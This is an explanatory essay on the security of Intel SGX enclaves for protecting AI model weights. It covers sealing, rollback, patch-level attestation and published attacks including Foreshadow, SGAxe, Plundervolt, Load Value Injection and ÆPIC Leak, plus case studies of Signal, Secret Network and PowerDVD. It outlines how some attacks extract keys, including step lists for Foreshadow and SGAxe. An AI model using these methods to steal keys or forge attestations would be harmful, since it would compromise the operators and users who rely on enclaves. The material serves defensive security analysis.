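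The enclave chooses which identity its seal key depends on. If it seals to MRENCLAVE, only the same program can open the file. An updated version cannot, so the company has to send the key again and can check the new program first. Anati and colleagues recommend sealing to MRENCLAVE for credentials that the owner would replace anyway after finding a vulnerability.

If the enclave seals to MRSIGNER, the author's later versions of the same product can open the file without contacting the company. The processor derives seal keys only for the enclave's own security version and earlier ones. A repaired program can therefore read its predecessor's files, but the vulnerable predecessor cannot read files that the repaired program has sealed under its higher version. Someone with the signing key and access to the server could sign a program that decrypts the file and prints its contents. This risk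 is greater than during a key release because nobody outside the machine checks anything before the file opens.

Sealing does not guarantee freshness. The earlier program that allows five guesses at a password might seal its count after each guess so that the count survives a restart. The host can keep a copy of the sealed file from before the first guess, stop the enclave after the fourth guess, put the old file back and start the enclave again. The file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the program begins again at zero. The counter tree that protects SGX memory does not prevent this rollback, because the file is outside the protected memory. The host could also start two enclaves from the same file and get five guesses from each.

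A rollback matters if the file records things that change, such as how many answers a customer has paid for or which users have lost access, but does no harm if the file contains only a key that never changes. The usual remedy is a counter outside the enclave that can only go up. The enclave advances the counter each time it seals a file and writes the new value into the file. When the enclave starts, it rejects any file whose value does not match the counter.

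Intel offered such counters through the management engine, a separate processor in the chipset, but using them added that processor to the TCB. The company that owns the weights could instead keep the counter on its own server, but the enclave would have to contact that server every time it started or changed its sealed data, so sealing would no longer make it independent of the company.

### What happens when a machine is out of date

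When someone finds a flaw in SGX, Intel usually fixes it with new microcode or firmware. A key owner must then check whether a particular machine has the fix, and cannot trust the host to report this. SGX therefore uses the processor's patch level when it derives keys. A processor can derive keys for its current level and earlier ones, but not for later ones, so a machine that can sign with the new level's key must have installed the patch. Intel issues a new certificate for that key, and verifiers can stop accepting the old one. This process, called TCB recovery, also lets verifiers reject attestation keys stolen from unpatched machines.

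The provider has to install the patches. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the operating system can load some patches while the machine is running, but it must then shut down and restart all enclaves. Other patches require new firmware from the server's manufacturer and a complete restart.

Intel also publishes a signed list of patch levels. The verifier looks up the level in the quote and reports a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". The result depends on which edition of the list the verifier uses. It can request the "early" edition, which Intel publishes on the day it discloses the flaws. Otherwise it receives the "standard" edition, which lags by 12 months:

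| TCB recovery | Early edition | Standard edition |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

The delay gives providers time to update their machines. But for a year after a flaw becomes public, it also allows a verifier with default settings to report a vulnerable machine as up to date. A key owner who distrusts the provider should therefore request the early edition.

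A verifier may accept a machine that is out of date. Intel leaves this decision to each customer and provides software for writing more detailed policies. The model's owner could refuse to release keys until the provider has installed the patch, but its service might then stop whenever an enclave restarted. It could instead allow a few weeks' grace, but the provider alone decides when to install the patch, and a dishonest one could use this time to exploit the flaw.

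The company might also tolerate some flaws and not others. Intel's verification library helps by returning a list of the security advisories that affect the machine. Intel found in connection with recovery 18, in autumn 2024, that the list could omit advisories about TDX. A software release in late 2025 fixed the problem. The status was accurate throughout, so policies that checked only the status were unaffected.

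With EPID, Intel had more influence over these decisions because it ran the service that checked the quotes. In 2022, it planned to start enforcing a set of updates through attestation, but some products had technical problems and partners asked for changes. Intel postponed enforcement and aimed to start it by April 18, 2023.

TCB recovery does not help with secrets that have already leaked. A host that used the flaw to copy the company's key can decrypt the weights on its disk at any later time. A new key protects only weights the company has not yet uploaded. The host may also have kept a sealed file from before the patch. If it can restart the machine with the old microcode, the processor will derive the old seal key, and the host can attack the enclave as the enclave opens the file.

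### What a quote does not establish

A valid quote establishes which program the processor loaded, and with which settings and patch level. Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". If the approved program contains a bug that lets a crafted prompt read its memory, the quote looks the same whether or not anyone has discovered the bug.

A key owner also cannot tell from the measurement what the program does. Someone has to audit the source code and compile it reproducibly, so that anyone who repeats the build gets the same measurement. Xie and colleagues built a relay for language-model requests with this in mind, and kept its request-handling code to 851 lines. They also planted ten faults in the code and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other all ten. A test with ten planted faults is weak evidence that such an audit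 would catch a subtle accidental bug.

Programs that are sound individually can be insecure in combination. Swami (2017) argues in *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* that developers must analyse all the enclaves that exchange messages as a single protocol and ensure that an attacker cannot simulate any part of it outside an enclave.

Quotes are also only as trustworthy as the attestation keys that sign them. Attackers later stole such keys, first with software and then with hardware attached to the memory bus.

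A quote and its DCAP certificate identify the processor, but not where it is or who can physically reach it. The provider could move the server to a laboratory and attach probes to its memory, and the enclave would still produce the same measurement and a valid signature.

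## Attacks from the host's own software, 2015 to 2020

Under SGX, the host still controls page tables, interrupts, paging and the processor's voltage. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers used each of these to attack enclaves. The early attacks worked only on programs whose behaviour depended on their secrets. From 2018, researchers could also read the memory of enclaves whose code had no flaws, including the Intel enclave that signs quotes.

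### Watching which pages a program uses

The processor reports an enclave's page faults to the operating system, which fetches the missing pages. In 2015, *Controlled-Channel Attacks* by Xu, Cui and Peinado showed that a dishonest operating system can deliberately mark pages as unavailable to learn the order in which the program uses them.

Suppose an enclave signs messages by raising a number m to a secret power d. A textbook method goes through the binary digits of d from left to right. For every digit it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies the result by m. With d = 1011, the program does this:

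| Digit | Steps | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, multiply | m |
| 0 | Square | m² |
| 1 | Square, multiply | m⁵ |
| 1 | Square, multiply | m¹¹ |

If the squaring and multiplying routines are on different pages, the operating system can block whichever page the program is not using. Each switch between routines then causes a fault, and the faults show which squarings are followed by a multiplication. Each of those squarings corresponds to a 1 bit in the key, so the operating system can recover a key such as 1011 without reading the enclave's memory. SGX cannot override the block, because every access needs permission from both the page tables and SGX's own table of page owners.

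Real programs put many routines on the same page. Xu and colleagues therefore ran each program beforehand on an unprotected machine and looked for sequences of pages, usually two or three long, that occurred only when the program called the routine of interest. This requires a copy of the program, which the host of an enclave normally has.

"Controlled-Channel Attacks" (2015) describes attacks on three widely used software libraries in Haven, a prototype that ran unmodified Windows programs in enclaves. FreeType draws each letter with a different series of commands, so the number of page faults identified the letter. Hunspell, a spell checker, loads its dictionary in a known order, so the attackers could record which pages held each word and recognise those pages when the program later looked the word up. The image library libjpeg takes a shortcut in plain areas of a picture, so the number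 of faults showed where the detail was.

| Program and input | What the operating system recovered | Normal time | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, a book of 39,719 words | Every character, in all ten runs | 5.16 s | 19.3 s |
| Hunspell, the same book | 88.8% of words exactly, and another 7.3% without a prefix or suffix | 0.12 s | 2.94 s |
| libjpeg, a 562 KB photograph | An outline of the picture | 0.08 s | 16.77 s |

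Some dictionary words shared the same pages, and the attackers used statistics on common word sequences to choose between them. In one passage "Grimm" came out as "grill", but the text was still easy to follow.

Earlier side-channel attacks usually had to average over many runs to remove noise, so they mostly targeted keys that a program used repeatedly. Page faults contain no noise, as *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) points out, and each of these page-fault attacks needed only one run.

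SGX processors were not yet on sale, so the times leave out the cost of leaving and re-entering a real enclave at each fault. The FreeType attack caused 28.9 million faults. Assuming each one took two microseconds longer on real hardware, the attack would take about another minute. A user might notice that delay, but the attacker can instead trace only a small part of the program's work. Drawing 5 KB of text, roughly a full screen, took 0.52 seconds under attack instead of 0.18.

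Xu and colleagues calculated that all their attacks would fail if the operating system could not remove pages of program code from memory, but SGX gave enclaves no way to prevent this. Other researchers proposed ways to suppress page faults while an enclave runs. In 2017, another team showed that the operating system can spy on an enclave without page faults, because the processor leaves other traces when it translates an address. Counting interruptions does not reliably detect attacks either, since some attacks cause few of them.

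### Cache timing and single steps

A page holds 64 cache lines, the 64-byte blocks in which the processor moves data, so an attacker who watches the cache sees more detail than one who watches pages. *SGX-Timing* describes an attack that recovered an AES encryption key from an enclave in less than 10 seconds, after 480 encrypted blocks on average. The enclave ran AES code from an old version of the OpenSSL library, in which table lookups depend on the key. The attacker had full administrator rights, which made measurement easier. The fix is a version of AES without secret-dependent table lookups.

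Interrupts gave the host still finer control. An operating system uses a hardware timer to regain control from running programs, and can set it to go off very soon after an enclave resumes. In 2017, Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx released SGX-Step, an open-source tool that uses the timer to stop an enclave after each page or even each instruction. This lets an attacker measure the cache between one instruction and the next, though SGX-Step doesn't reveal secrets by itself. Intel later introduced AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave run its own protective code after an interruption. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) added coverage of AEX-Notify in its January 2024 edition.

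### How Foreshadow read an enclave's memory

Enclave developers can avoid the leaks described so far by writing code whose steps do not depend on secrets, but this did not help against Foreshadow. Two teams discovered the attack independently, notified Intel on January 3 and January 23, 2018, and published together that August. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first direct attack on enclave secrecy that requires no assumptions about the code inside.

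Foreshadow exploits speculative execution. To save time, a processor starts later instructions before it has finished checking whether an earlier one is allowed. If the earlier one is forbidden, the processor discards the results. However, data that the discarded instructions loaded stays in the cache, and a program can detect that data by timing its own memory accesses.

Meltdown, an attack published in January 2018, used this to read the memory of the operating system's kernel. It failed against SGX because a forbidden read of an enclave page returns all ones instead of causing a fault, so the later instructions never receive the enclave's data.

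The Foreshadow researchers found that this protection took effect only if the ordinary page-table check succeeded first. If the page tables marked the page as absent, the translation failed early. The processor would eventually report a fault, but in the meantime it used the physical address that was still in the page table and looked for it in the level-one (L1) cache, the small cache closest to the core. Data there is unencrypted. The attack reads one byte as follows:

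1. The attacker makes sure that the enclave's byte is in the L1 cache, marks its page as absent, and prepares an array of 256 slots, none of which is in the cache.
2. The attacker's program tries to read the byte. Before the processor rejects the read, it passes the byte to the next instructions, which load the slot with that number. If the byte is 83, they load slot 83.
3. The processor reports the fault and discards the results, but slot 83 stays in the cache.
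4. The program times a read of every slot. Slot 83 responds much faster than the others, so the byte was 83.

Recovering the company's 32-byte key would take 32 repetitions if each succeeded. The researchers give no success rate in their 2019 account, but they mention that tiny changes in how the program used the slots could make the attack succeed or fail.

A host could read an enclave's key without waiting for the enclave to use it. When the operating system moves an enclave page back from ordinary memory, the processor decrypts it and leaves the whole page in the L1 cache. By moving pages out and in, the operating system could load any part of the enclave into that cache and read it there, even when the enclave was not running. With SGX-Step, it could also stop the enclave at a chosen instruction and read the register contents that SGX saves in the enclave's memory.

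The basic attack did not need administrator rights, because an ordinary program can mark its own pages as inaccessible. Intel confirmed that all its Core processors with SGX were vulnerable. It also found that related attacks, which the researchers named Foreshadow-NG, might let one virtual machine read data belonging to the hypervisor or other virtual machines.

Intel's microcode update clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave. According to Anjuna, which sells software for running applications in enclaves, Intel also raised the patch level and moved updated machines to a new attestation group so that verifiers could reject machines in the old group, a process called TCB recovery. Victims probably could not tell whether anyone had used the flaw before the update, according to the researchers' *Foreshadow* website (2018), because the attack leaves no trace in typical log files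 and an administrator can alter the logs anyway.

### Why the attestation key mattered more than any one secret

The researchers also used Foreshadow on Intel's quoting enclave, whose attestation key was in a sealed file on the host's disk. They read the seal key from the enclave's memory and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They then signed quotes for enclaves that did not exist, and Intel's attestation service approved the quotes.

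This lets the provider obtain the key for the model's weights without attacking the company's enclave or even starting it. The provider runs an ordinary program that generates a key pair and signs a quote containing the approved measurement, the right settings, the company's nonce and the program's public key. The company performs every check, finds nothing wrong and sends the key for the weights in a form that the provider can decrypt.

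A stolen attestation key can do more harm than a stolen application key, which exposes only what it protects. A thief with an attestation key can use it to deceive every key owner who accepts it, including owners whose enclaves have never run on the attacked machine. The thief can also invent results and claim that an enclave computed them.

Intel's EPID scheme widened the damage because a verifier that used its anonymous mode could not distinguish the stolen key from any other in the group. One vulnerable machine could therefore cast doubt on millions until Intel revoked the key or the group. Intel also offered a mode that let a verifier link quotes from the same machine. *SGAxe* by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin notes that Intel did not recommend the anonymous mode by default, which limited the problem.

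Under DCAP, a key stolen from one processor can sign quotes only for that processor. A company with a list of its provider's processors could therefore reject quotes signed with keys that outsiders stole from other machines. This would not help against the provider itself, which can steal a key from a processor on the list.

Van Bulck and colleagues also noted how one failure led to the next. SGX's memory protection protected the seal keys, the seal keys protected the attestation key, and remote users relied on the attestation key for everything else. An attacker with the seal key could also alter a sealed file and reseal it, and the enclave would accept it as genuine.

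### SGAxe and a machine with every patch

After Foreshadow, researchers found that small buffers between the processor's caches leaked data in a similar way. Intel issued microcode that overwrites these buffers when the processor switches between programs, and it built hardware protections into new processors. CacheOut, published in January 2020, bypassed the overwriting. The attacker fills the L1 cache to force the enclave's data out through one of the buffers, then reads it there by speculative execution.

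SGAxe applied CacheOut to Intel's quoting enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues attacked a Core i9-9900K, a newer processor with hardware protections against Meltdown, Foreshadow and the first buffer leaks. They installed the latest microcode and Intel's latest quoting enclave, and verified that Intel's attestation service rated the machine as trustworthy.

The quoting enclave erases its seal key immediately after use, so the attackers had to stop it before then. They blocked access to selected pages, as in the 2015 attack, to stop the enclave once it had loaded the key and prepared it for decryption. They kept it stopped while they repeatedly moved the page with the key out of the reserved memory and back. Each time, a decrypted copy passed through the cache, and a program on the same processor core collected the bytes.

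AES expands a 16-byte key into a series of round keys before it decrypts anything. SGAxe targeted 176 bytes of these round keys and, over five runs, recovered an average of 148.6 bytes correctly, or about 84 percent. The attackers did not know which bytes were wrong, but AES computes each round key from the one before, so they could check neighbouring bytes for consistency and correct the errors. Any complete round key is enough to calculate all the others and the original key. This took seconds on a laptop. The attackers then used the seal key to decrypt the file that held the attestation key.

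The attack relied on TSX, a processor feature for grouping memory operations. Operating systems had turned TSX off by default on such machines, but the attackers turned it back on. A safe setting protects a key owner only if the host cannot change it or if the quote shows the change.

The researchers reported the leak in October 2019, and Intel planned to release the microcode fix on June 9, 2020. For about eight months, a company that followed Intel's advice and accepted only fully updated machines could still have sent its key to a host that could read it.

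### Wrong results from too little voltage

A processor needs less voltage when it runs slowly, so many Intel processors let privileged software adjust the voltage to save power or reduce heat. If the voltage is too low for the processor's speed, the processor makes mistakes. Plundervolt, an attack published in December 2019, lowers the voltage just enough to corrupt a calculation inside an enclave without crashing the machine. The memory encryption engine does not detect the error, because the processor computes the wrong value before writing it to memory.

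One faulty RSA signature can reveal the private key. Many programs compute RSA signatures in two halves, one for each of two secret primes, p and q. The public key contains their product N and an exponent e. For a correct signature s of a message m, sᵉ − m is a multiple of N. If the fault affects only the half for q, sᵉ − m is still divisible by p but not by q, so an attacker can find p as the greatest common divisor of sᵉ − m and N.

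As a small example, let p = 3, q = 11, N = 33 and e = 3. The correct signature of the message 5 is 14. Suppose the fault turns it into 26. Then 26³ − 5 = 17,571, and the largest number that divides both 17,571 and 33 is 3, which is p. Dividing 33 by 3 gives q, and the attacker can compute the private key from the two primes. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, but finding a common divisor is fast for numbers of any practical size.

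Plundervolt recovered an RSA key from one suitable faulty signature. It recovered an AES key in a couple of minutes by comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same data. It also showed that a fault in calculating a memory address could make a correct program write outside the memory it had reserved.

An enclave can protect an RSA key by checking each signature before releasing it, but checking every calculation in a larger program would be hard. Intel's fix was a set of microcode and firmware updates that let a machine disable the voltage controls, and attestation shows whether a machine has done so.

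### Feeding false values to an enclave

Load Value Injection, published in March 2020, reverses the buffer attacks. The attacker puts a value in a buffer, rather than reading what the enclave left there, and causes one of the enclave's memory reads to fault. The processor briefly runs the enclave's code with the attacker's value, then discards the results. By then, the enclave may have used the value as an address or jumped to the wrong routine, leaving traces of a secret in the cache.

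In one demonstration, the processor briefly carried out AES steps with zeros in place of the round keys, and the researchers recovered the real key from the traces.

Intel responded by changing its compiler tools, which translate source code into instructions. The tools insert barriers that make the processor wait for a memory read to finish before it continues. A full fix needs a barrier after almost every read that could receive a false value. In the researchers' prototypes of this fix, programs ran 2 to 19 times slower, depending on the program and the method.

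An enclave that signs a message in one millisecond could tolerate even the worst case of 19 milliseconds, because few users would notice the delay. For a program that constantly reads large amounts of data, the same fix could add more delay than memory encryption and attestation combined. The fix also helped the SGAxe attackers, because it sent every return from a routine through a common piece of code. By blocking the page that held this code, they could stop the quoting enclave exactly where they wanted.

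### "A matter for the enclave developer"

Intel stated in its documentation that SGX does not defend against side channels and that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer". It took a similar line in public after Lipp and Schwarz, two researchers from Graz, presented a way to steal Bitcoins with the help of SGX. Intel dismissed it as a known method, according to The Register's *Intel shrugs off ‘new’ side-channel attacks on branch prediction units and SGX* (2018).

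The standard way to meet this duty in cryptography is to write constant-time code. A constant-time program runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory addresses in the same order whatever its secrets are, and it avoids instructions whose speed depends on secret values. The name is slightly misleading because a fixed running time is only part of the aim.

The signing program can meet this standard if it multiplies after every squaring, even when the digit is 0, and then chooses between the squared result r and the multiplied result t by arithmetic:

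new result = (t AND mask) OR (r AND NOT mask)

The mask is all ones if the digit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The program executes the same instructions either way, so the page faults show four squarings and four multiplications for every four-digit key. Half the digits of a typical key are 0, so the old program needed about 1.5 operations per digit. The new one always needs two, a third more. Programs that look up values in a table can read every entry and use the same kind of masking to keep the one they need.

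Xu and colleagues accepted Intel's position for the small security programs that SGX was designed for, because the developers of those programs could hide memory accesses themselves. They doubted that developers of ordinary software could do the same, and the three programs they attacked illustrate the difficulty.

The Hunspell dictionary has 62,353 words. If the program had to read every entry to hide which word it was looking up, checking the book of 39,719 words would take almost 2.5 billion reads, even with only one lookup per word. libjpeg would have to give up its shortcut for plain areas, which its programmers say can simplify half or more of the column calculations in a typical picture. FreeType would have to execute the same steps for a full stop as for the most complicated letter in the font. Oblivious RAM could hide the addresses with less work than reading everything, but it also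 adds considerable overhead.

A programmer also has to identify everything that is secret. In a signing program, this is the key and the values computed from it. In a word processor, it is the whole document, and almost every part of the program handles some of it.

Language models fall between these extremes. Multiplying by a matrix of weights normally means reading all of them in the same order, whatever their values, so the addresses reveal little about the weights. Prompts are harder to hide, because a program first splits them into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a vocabulary, as Hunspell looks up words. Some models also choose which groups of weights to use based on the prompt, and that choice would show in their memory accesses.

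*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) described a cache attack on the signing code in Intel's quoting enclave. The attack combined small leaks from about 8,000 signatures to recover part of the long-term secret key. That part was not enough to forge quotes, but whoever ran the attestation service could have used it to link a machine's supposedly anonymous signatures. Intel's cryptography specialists had failed to make their most sensitive enclave fully constant-time at the first attempt, so most application developers would probably do worse.

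Speculative execution makes the duty harder, because the processor may briefly run instructions that the program's logic rules out. The SGXPectre attack made an enclave speculatively run a sequence of its own instructions that leaked a secret. Intel told SGX developers that software, not microcode, had to prevent a related problem, in which the processor runs ahead before checking that a position lies within a table. Intel updated its development kit but warned that recompiling with it would not fix every case, so developers also had to review their code.

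For several of the attacks, however, constant-time code was beside the point:

| Attack | Does constant-time code prevent it? | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults and cache timing, with or without single-stepping | Yes, if it covers every secret | Changes to the enclave's code |
| SGXPectre | Not by itself | Changes to the enclave's code and microcode |
| Foreshadow | No | Microcode |
| SGAxe | No | Microcode |
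| Plundervolt | No | Microcode and firmware |
| Load Value Injection | No | Recompiling the enclave with barriers |

The *Foreshadow* website states that the attack works even if the enclave's code is "perfect", and SGAxe read the quoting enclave while it was not running. Enclave developers could not have prevented either attack by writing better code. Intel's reply is reasonable for a small enclave that handles a key and faces an attacker who watches pages or the cache, but it does not cover faults in the processor, which only Intel could repair. Intel treated Foreshadow and SGAxe as its own to fix.

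Enclave developers also have to keep up with newly discovered attacks. Recent editions of Cybernetica's overview have added attacks that measure the processor's power consumption and others that send an enclave malicious signals. A developer who followed all of Intel's advice in 2019 still had to rebuild the enclave in 2020 to guard against Load Value Injection. Rebuilding changed the enclave's measurement, so key owners who accept only exact measurements had to approve the new one.

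## Stolen keys and late patches in services built on SGX, 2017 to 2023

Most early examples of SGX put the enclave on a customer's PC, so that a media company could send a film there without letting the customer copy it. The messaging app Signal instead put an enclave on its own servers to hide users' data from itself and from anyone who broke in, as moxie0 explained in *Technology preview* (2017). Other services later used enclaves to protect private transactions on a blockchain and the keys to Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. By the end of 2022, researchers had extracted the secret keys of both.

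### How Signal hid address books from its own servers

A new Signal user wants to know who in their address book already uses the app. Signal's servers used to compare hashes of phone numbers, but there are so few possible phone numbers that anyone can hash them all and look up the number behind each hash. With the SGX enclave, the user's phone checks the attestation, then sends the address book over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Signal also published the enclave's source code with a reproducible build.

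The host could still watch which memory the enclave read, as in the attack on the Hunspell spell checker. Reading the entire table of registered users for every contact would hide the lookups but take far too long with a billion users.

Signal's enclave reverses the search by collecting requests from many users, putting all their contacts into a small table, and going through the list of registered users once to look up each one in that table. The host can see which part of the table the enclave checks, but that depends only on the registered user's number. To hide where each contact is stored, the enclave writes to every part of the table once for each contact.

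Suppose a batch contains 10,000 contacts and the table has 2,000 parts with room for 12 contacts each. Comparing every contact with a billion users would take 10 trillion comparisons. Filling the table takes 20 million writes, and the search then takes about 12 billion comparisons, roughly 800 times fewer. In *Technology Deep Dive*, gconnell (2022) later presented a faster form of oblivious RAM for Signal's enclaves.

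### A PIN with a limited number of guesses

Signal also wanted people who had lost their phones to recover their data with a short PIN. If the PIN alone protected the data, a thief with a copy could try every PIN in turn. Signal's solution is a real version of the program that allows five guesses at a password. jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, describes these steps:

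1. The phone puts the PIN through Argon2, a deliberately slow function, and derives a login token and a secret value c1 from the result.
2. It generates a random 32-byte value c2 and combines the two values with a keyed hash: master key = HMAC-SHA256(c1, c2).
3. The enclave stores the login token and c2.
4. A new phone can compute the token and c1 from the PIN, but needs the enclave for c2. The enclave releases c2 only to someone with the right token, and stops after a set number of wrong attempts.

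The enclave keeps the count of wrong guesses only in memory, because the host could roll back a file on disk. Enclaves in several datacentres hold copies in case one fails. If each copy allowed ten guesses, a dishonest operator could start 1,000 copies, isolate them from each other and get 10,000 guesses. Signal's enclaves use Raft, a protocol in which most of the copies have to agree on every change, so an isolated copy cannot answer.

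Signal's build tools also insert a barrier against speculative execution before every conditional branch in the enclave's code. The LLVM compiler's documentation calls the slowdown from this method "catastrophic", but account recovery still works if it takes slightly longer.

Signal later put the enclave on its servers, according to *Why is Signal asking users to set a PIN*. An attacker who read the enclave's memory would bypass the guess limit but would still have to guess the PIN. At an assumed one second per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take less than three hours. A random 12-word passphrase would still be infeasible to guess, and the attacker could not derive the master key from c2 alone.

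### One decryption key for a whole blockchain

The Secret Network is a blockchain (a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain) that keeps users' transactions private. It launched private programs in September 2020 and had a market value of about $150 million two years later, according to van Schaik, Seto and colleagues in *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.fail. Each computer in the network, called a node, runs an enclave, and every enclave holds the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed. The keys that decrypt transactions and account balances all derive from this seed.

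Anyone could add an ordinary node if its enclave passed attestation. Existing nodes checked the new enclave's measurement and Intel's verdict on its quote, then sent it the encrypted seed over the blockchain. The new enclave sealed the seed on the node's disk. Only operators who wanted to propose new blocks had to put up a deposit, which was at least $35,100.

The designers did not rely on SGX to protect money. The nodes agree on the order of transactions outside their enclaves, so a thief with the seed could read everyone's balance but not spend their money.

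### Disc keys on the viewer's own PC

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs. Its SGX enclave had to keep the disc keys from the viewer, who owns the PC and controls its operating system. PowerDVD came without these keys, and CyberLink's server sent them only after the enclave had proved it was genuine.

Signal could patch its own servers, but CyberLink depended on home users to install firmware updates that many would find difficult. CyberLink chose to accept PCs that Intel's service reported as out of date.

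Van Schaik and colleagues could therefore use a known attack, Foreshadow, which Intel had patched in 2018, to steal the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They signed a false quote with this key, and CyberLink's server sent the disc keys to a program running outside SGX. They then played an unmodified disc in another video player on a Linux computer without SGX.

### Stale data from the interrupt controller

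The Secret Network was stricter than CyberLink and checked new nodes for known flaws. But its key became accessible through ÆPIC Leak, an attack that Borrello, Kogler and colleagues reported to Intel in December 2021 and published in a paper of the same name in August 2022.

Each processor core has an interrupt controller, which notifies it when a device or timer needs attention. The operating system reads the controller's settings at special memory addresses. Each setting occupies the first 4 bytes of a 16-byte slot, and Intel's manuals leave the other 12 bytes undefined. On the affected processors, the controller returns a setting through a buffer that also carries data between the second- and third-level caches, and it overwrites only 4 bytes of that buffer. If the buffer last carried 16 bytes of an enclave's key, the operating system receives the 4-byte setting and 12 bytes of the key.

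ÆPIC Leak gets the data itself from an ordinary read, whereas Foreshadow and SGAxe had to infer each byte from the speed of memory accesses. The only noise in ÆPIC Leak comes from other programs whose data passes through the same buffer.

The host can send any enclave page through the buffer by moving the page out of enclave memory and back in, as with Foreshadow. The flaw exposes three quarters of the bytes in every second cache line, or 37.5 percent of a page. Borrello and colleagues filled the gaps by reading the saved registers of an interrupted enclave. They recovered an AES key in 94 of 100 attempts, taking 1.35 seconds on average, and extracted Intel's attestation key.

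The attack leaked data at a measured 334.8 bytes per second. Extracting a 32-byte key would take about a tenth of a second, while 140 GB of weights would take 13 years. The attack requires administrator rights, and the hypervisors the researchers examined do not give customers' virtual machines access to the real controller. It therefore mattered mainly to SGX, which is supposed to protect data even from an administrator.

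### Why unpatched machines still passed attestation

Intel's microcode fix did not immediately protect services that relied on attestation. With EPID attestation, the processor derives its keys before the operating system starts, so a patch that the operating system loads later can fix the flaw but cannot raise the patch level in the attestation quote. The machine's owner needs new firmware from the manufacturer to raise it.

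To measure patch delays, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers. They extracted about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a particular product. The typical manufacturer took a median of 52 days after public disclosure to release a fix. HP was fastest at 25 days, and Lenovo was slowest at 125. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of the six flaws within a week, but those updates could not restore a machine's attestation status.

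These figures are optimistic because they leave out products that never received a fix. They also show only when a fix became available, and the researchers suspect that many owners never installed it.

Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak on August 9, 2022, but planned to give manufacturers until March 7, 2023 before its attestation service rejected unpatched machines. Until then, the service would have rated those machines as trustworthy even though the attack code was public. After van Schaik and colleagues contacted Intel, the company brought the date forward to November 29, 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

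### How the researchers obtained the Secret Network's key

Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a newer Xeon processor that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and supported the server feature required by the Secret Network's documentation. They registered the server by following the normal instructions and received a sealed copy of the seed. The network's users had thought they were safe from ÆPIC Leak because none of the processors attacked in the original paper supported the required feature.

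The researchers then stopped the enclave as it unsealed the file, read parts of the expanded AES key and calculated the rest, much as in the SGAxe attack. Andrew Miller, one of the lead researchers, said they "ended up finding the master decryption key for the whole network", according to The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022). They tested the master key only on their own transactions and on a hidden image they had attached to a digital token.

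An attacker had to act quickly only in the first stage, registering a node. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that anyone with a suitable PC could do this without expertise before October 4, 2022, when the network's developers stopped registrations. The attacker could then work on the sealed file offline, even years later. Someone who rented a cloud server could not carry out the attack, but the cloud provider's administrators plausibly could.

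Secret Network (2022) reported that about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. It traced nearly all the others to known operators and was confident that nobody had leaked data. The researchers disagreed, because an attacker could use an existing node to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving a record on the blockchain. Secret Network called such an attack implausible, but a count of registrations cannot rule one out. Van Schaik and colleagues advised users to assume that all past transactions were exposed.

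### Why one weak machine was enough

When every machine holds the same key, an attacker needs to break into only one to steal it. If each of 100 machines independently has a 1 percent chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An open network is more exposed because an attacker can buy a vulnerable machine and add it.

Model weights are a shared secret of this kind, even if a company encrypts them with a different key for each server.

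Older machines add to the problem because manufacturers eventually stop supporting them. Downfall, an attack published in 2023, leaks data from the wide registers that Intel's AES instructions use. Van Schaik and colleagues list it as affecting all eight of the processor families they surveyed, which were released between 2015 and 2021. Intel patched seven of them but not the oldest, Skylake, which had reached the end of its support. A service that shares one key across machines must either exclude such machines or accept that their owners may be able to extract the key.

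Turning them away became harder for PowerDVD after Intel dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation consumer processors, a decision that Borrello and colleagues date to January 2022. Newer PCs could not run the enclave, so CyberLink's customers had to keep older ones. Intel continued to offer SGX on server processors.

### Which design choices limited the damage

How much an attacker gains from one compromised machine depends on what the service put in its enclave:

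| Service | Who runs the machine | What a compromised enclave exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal contact discovery | Signal | Address books in the requests it handles |
| Signal PIN recovery | Signal | Tokens and c2 values for one group of users, whose PINs the attacker must still guess |
| Secret Network | Anyone who passes attestation | Every private transaction since the launch |
| PowerDVD | The viewer | Keys that work in other players until someone revokes them |

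Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that CyberLink could have reduced its exposure by dividing PowerDVD's users into small groups and giving each group different keys. If a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could trace it to one group and revoke that group's keys for future discs.

The Secret Network had used the same seed since its launch, and its original design made the seed hard to change. After the disclosure, its developers moved the network to a new seed, but this could not protect transactions that an attacker had already copied from the public ledger. Changing the seed regularly would have limited a thief to the transactions of one period.

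Strict patch policies gave only partial protection. Signal's app required the latest microcode and refused servers with certain risky features switched on, such as hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a core. Signal had to keep its servers patched or its users could not connect. But a policy that relies on Intel's verdict cannot reject a vulnerable machine before Intel does. In November 2022, the Secret Network closed this gap by working with Intel to identify the affected types of processor and blocking them itself.

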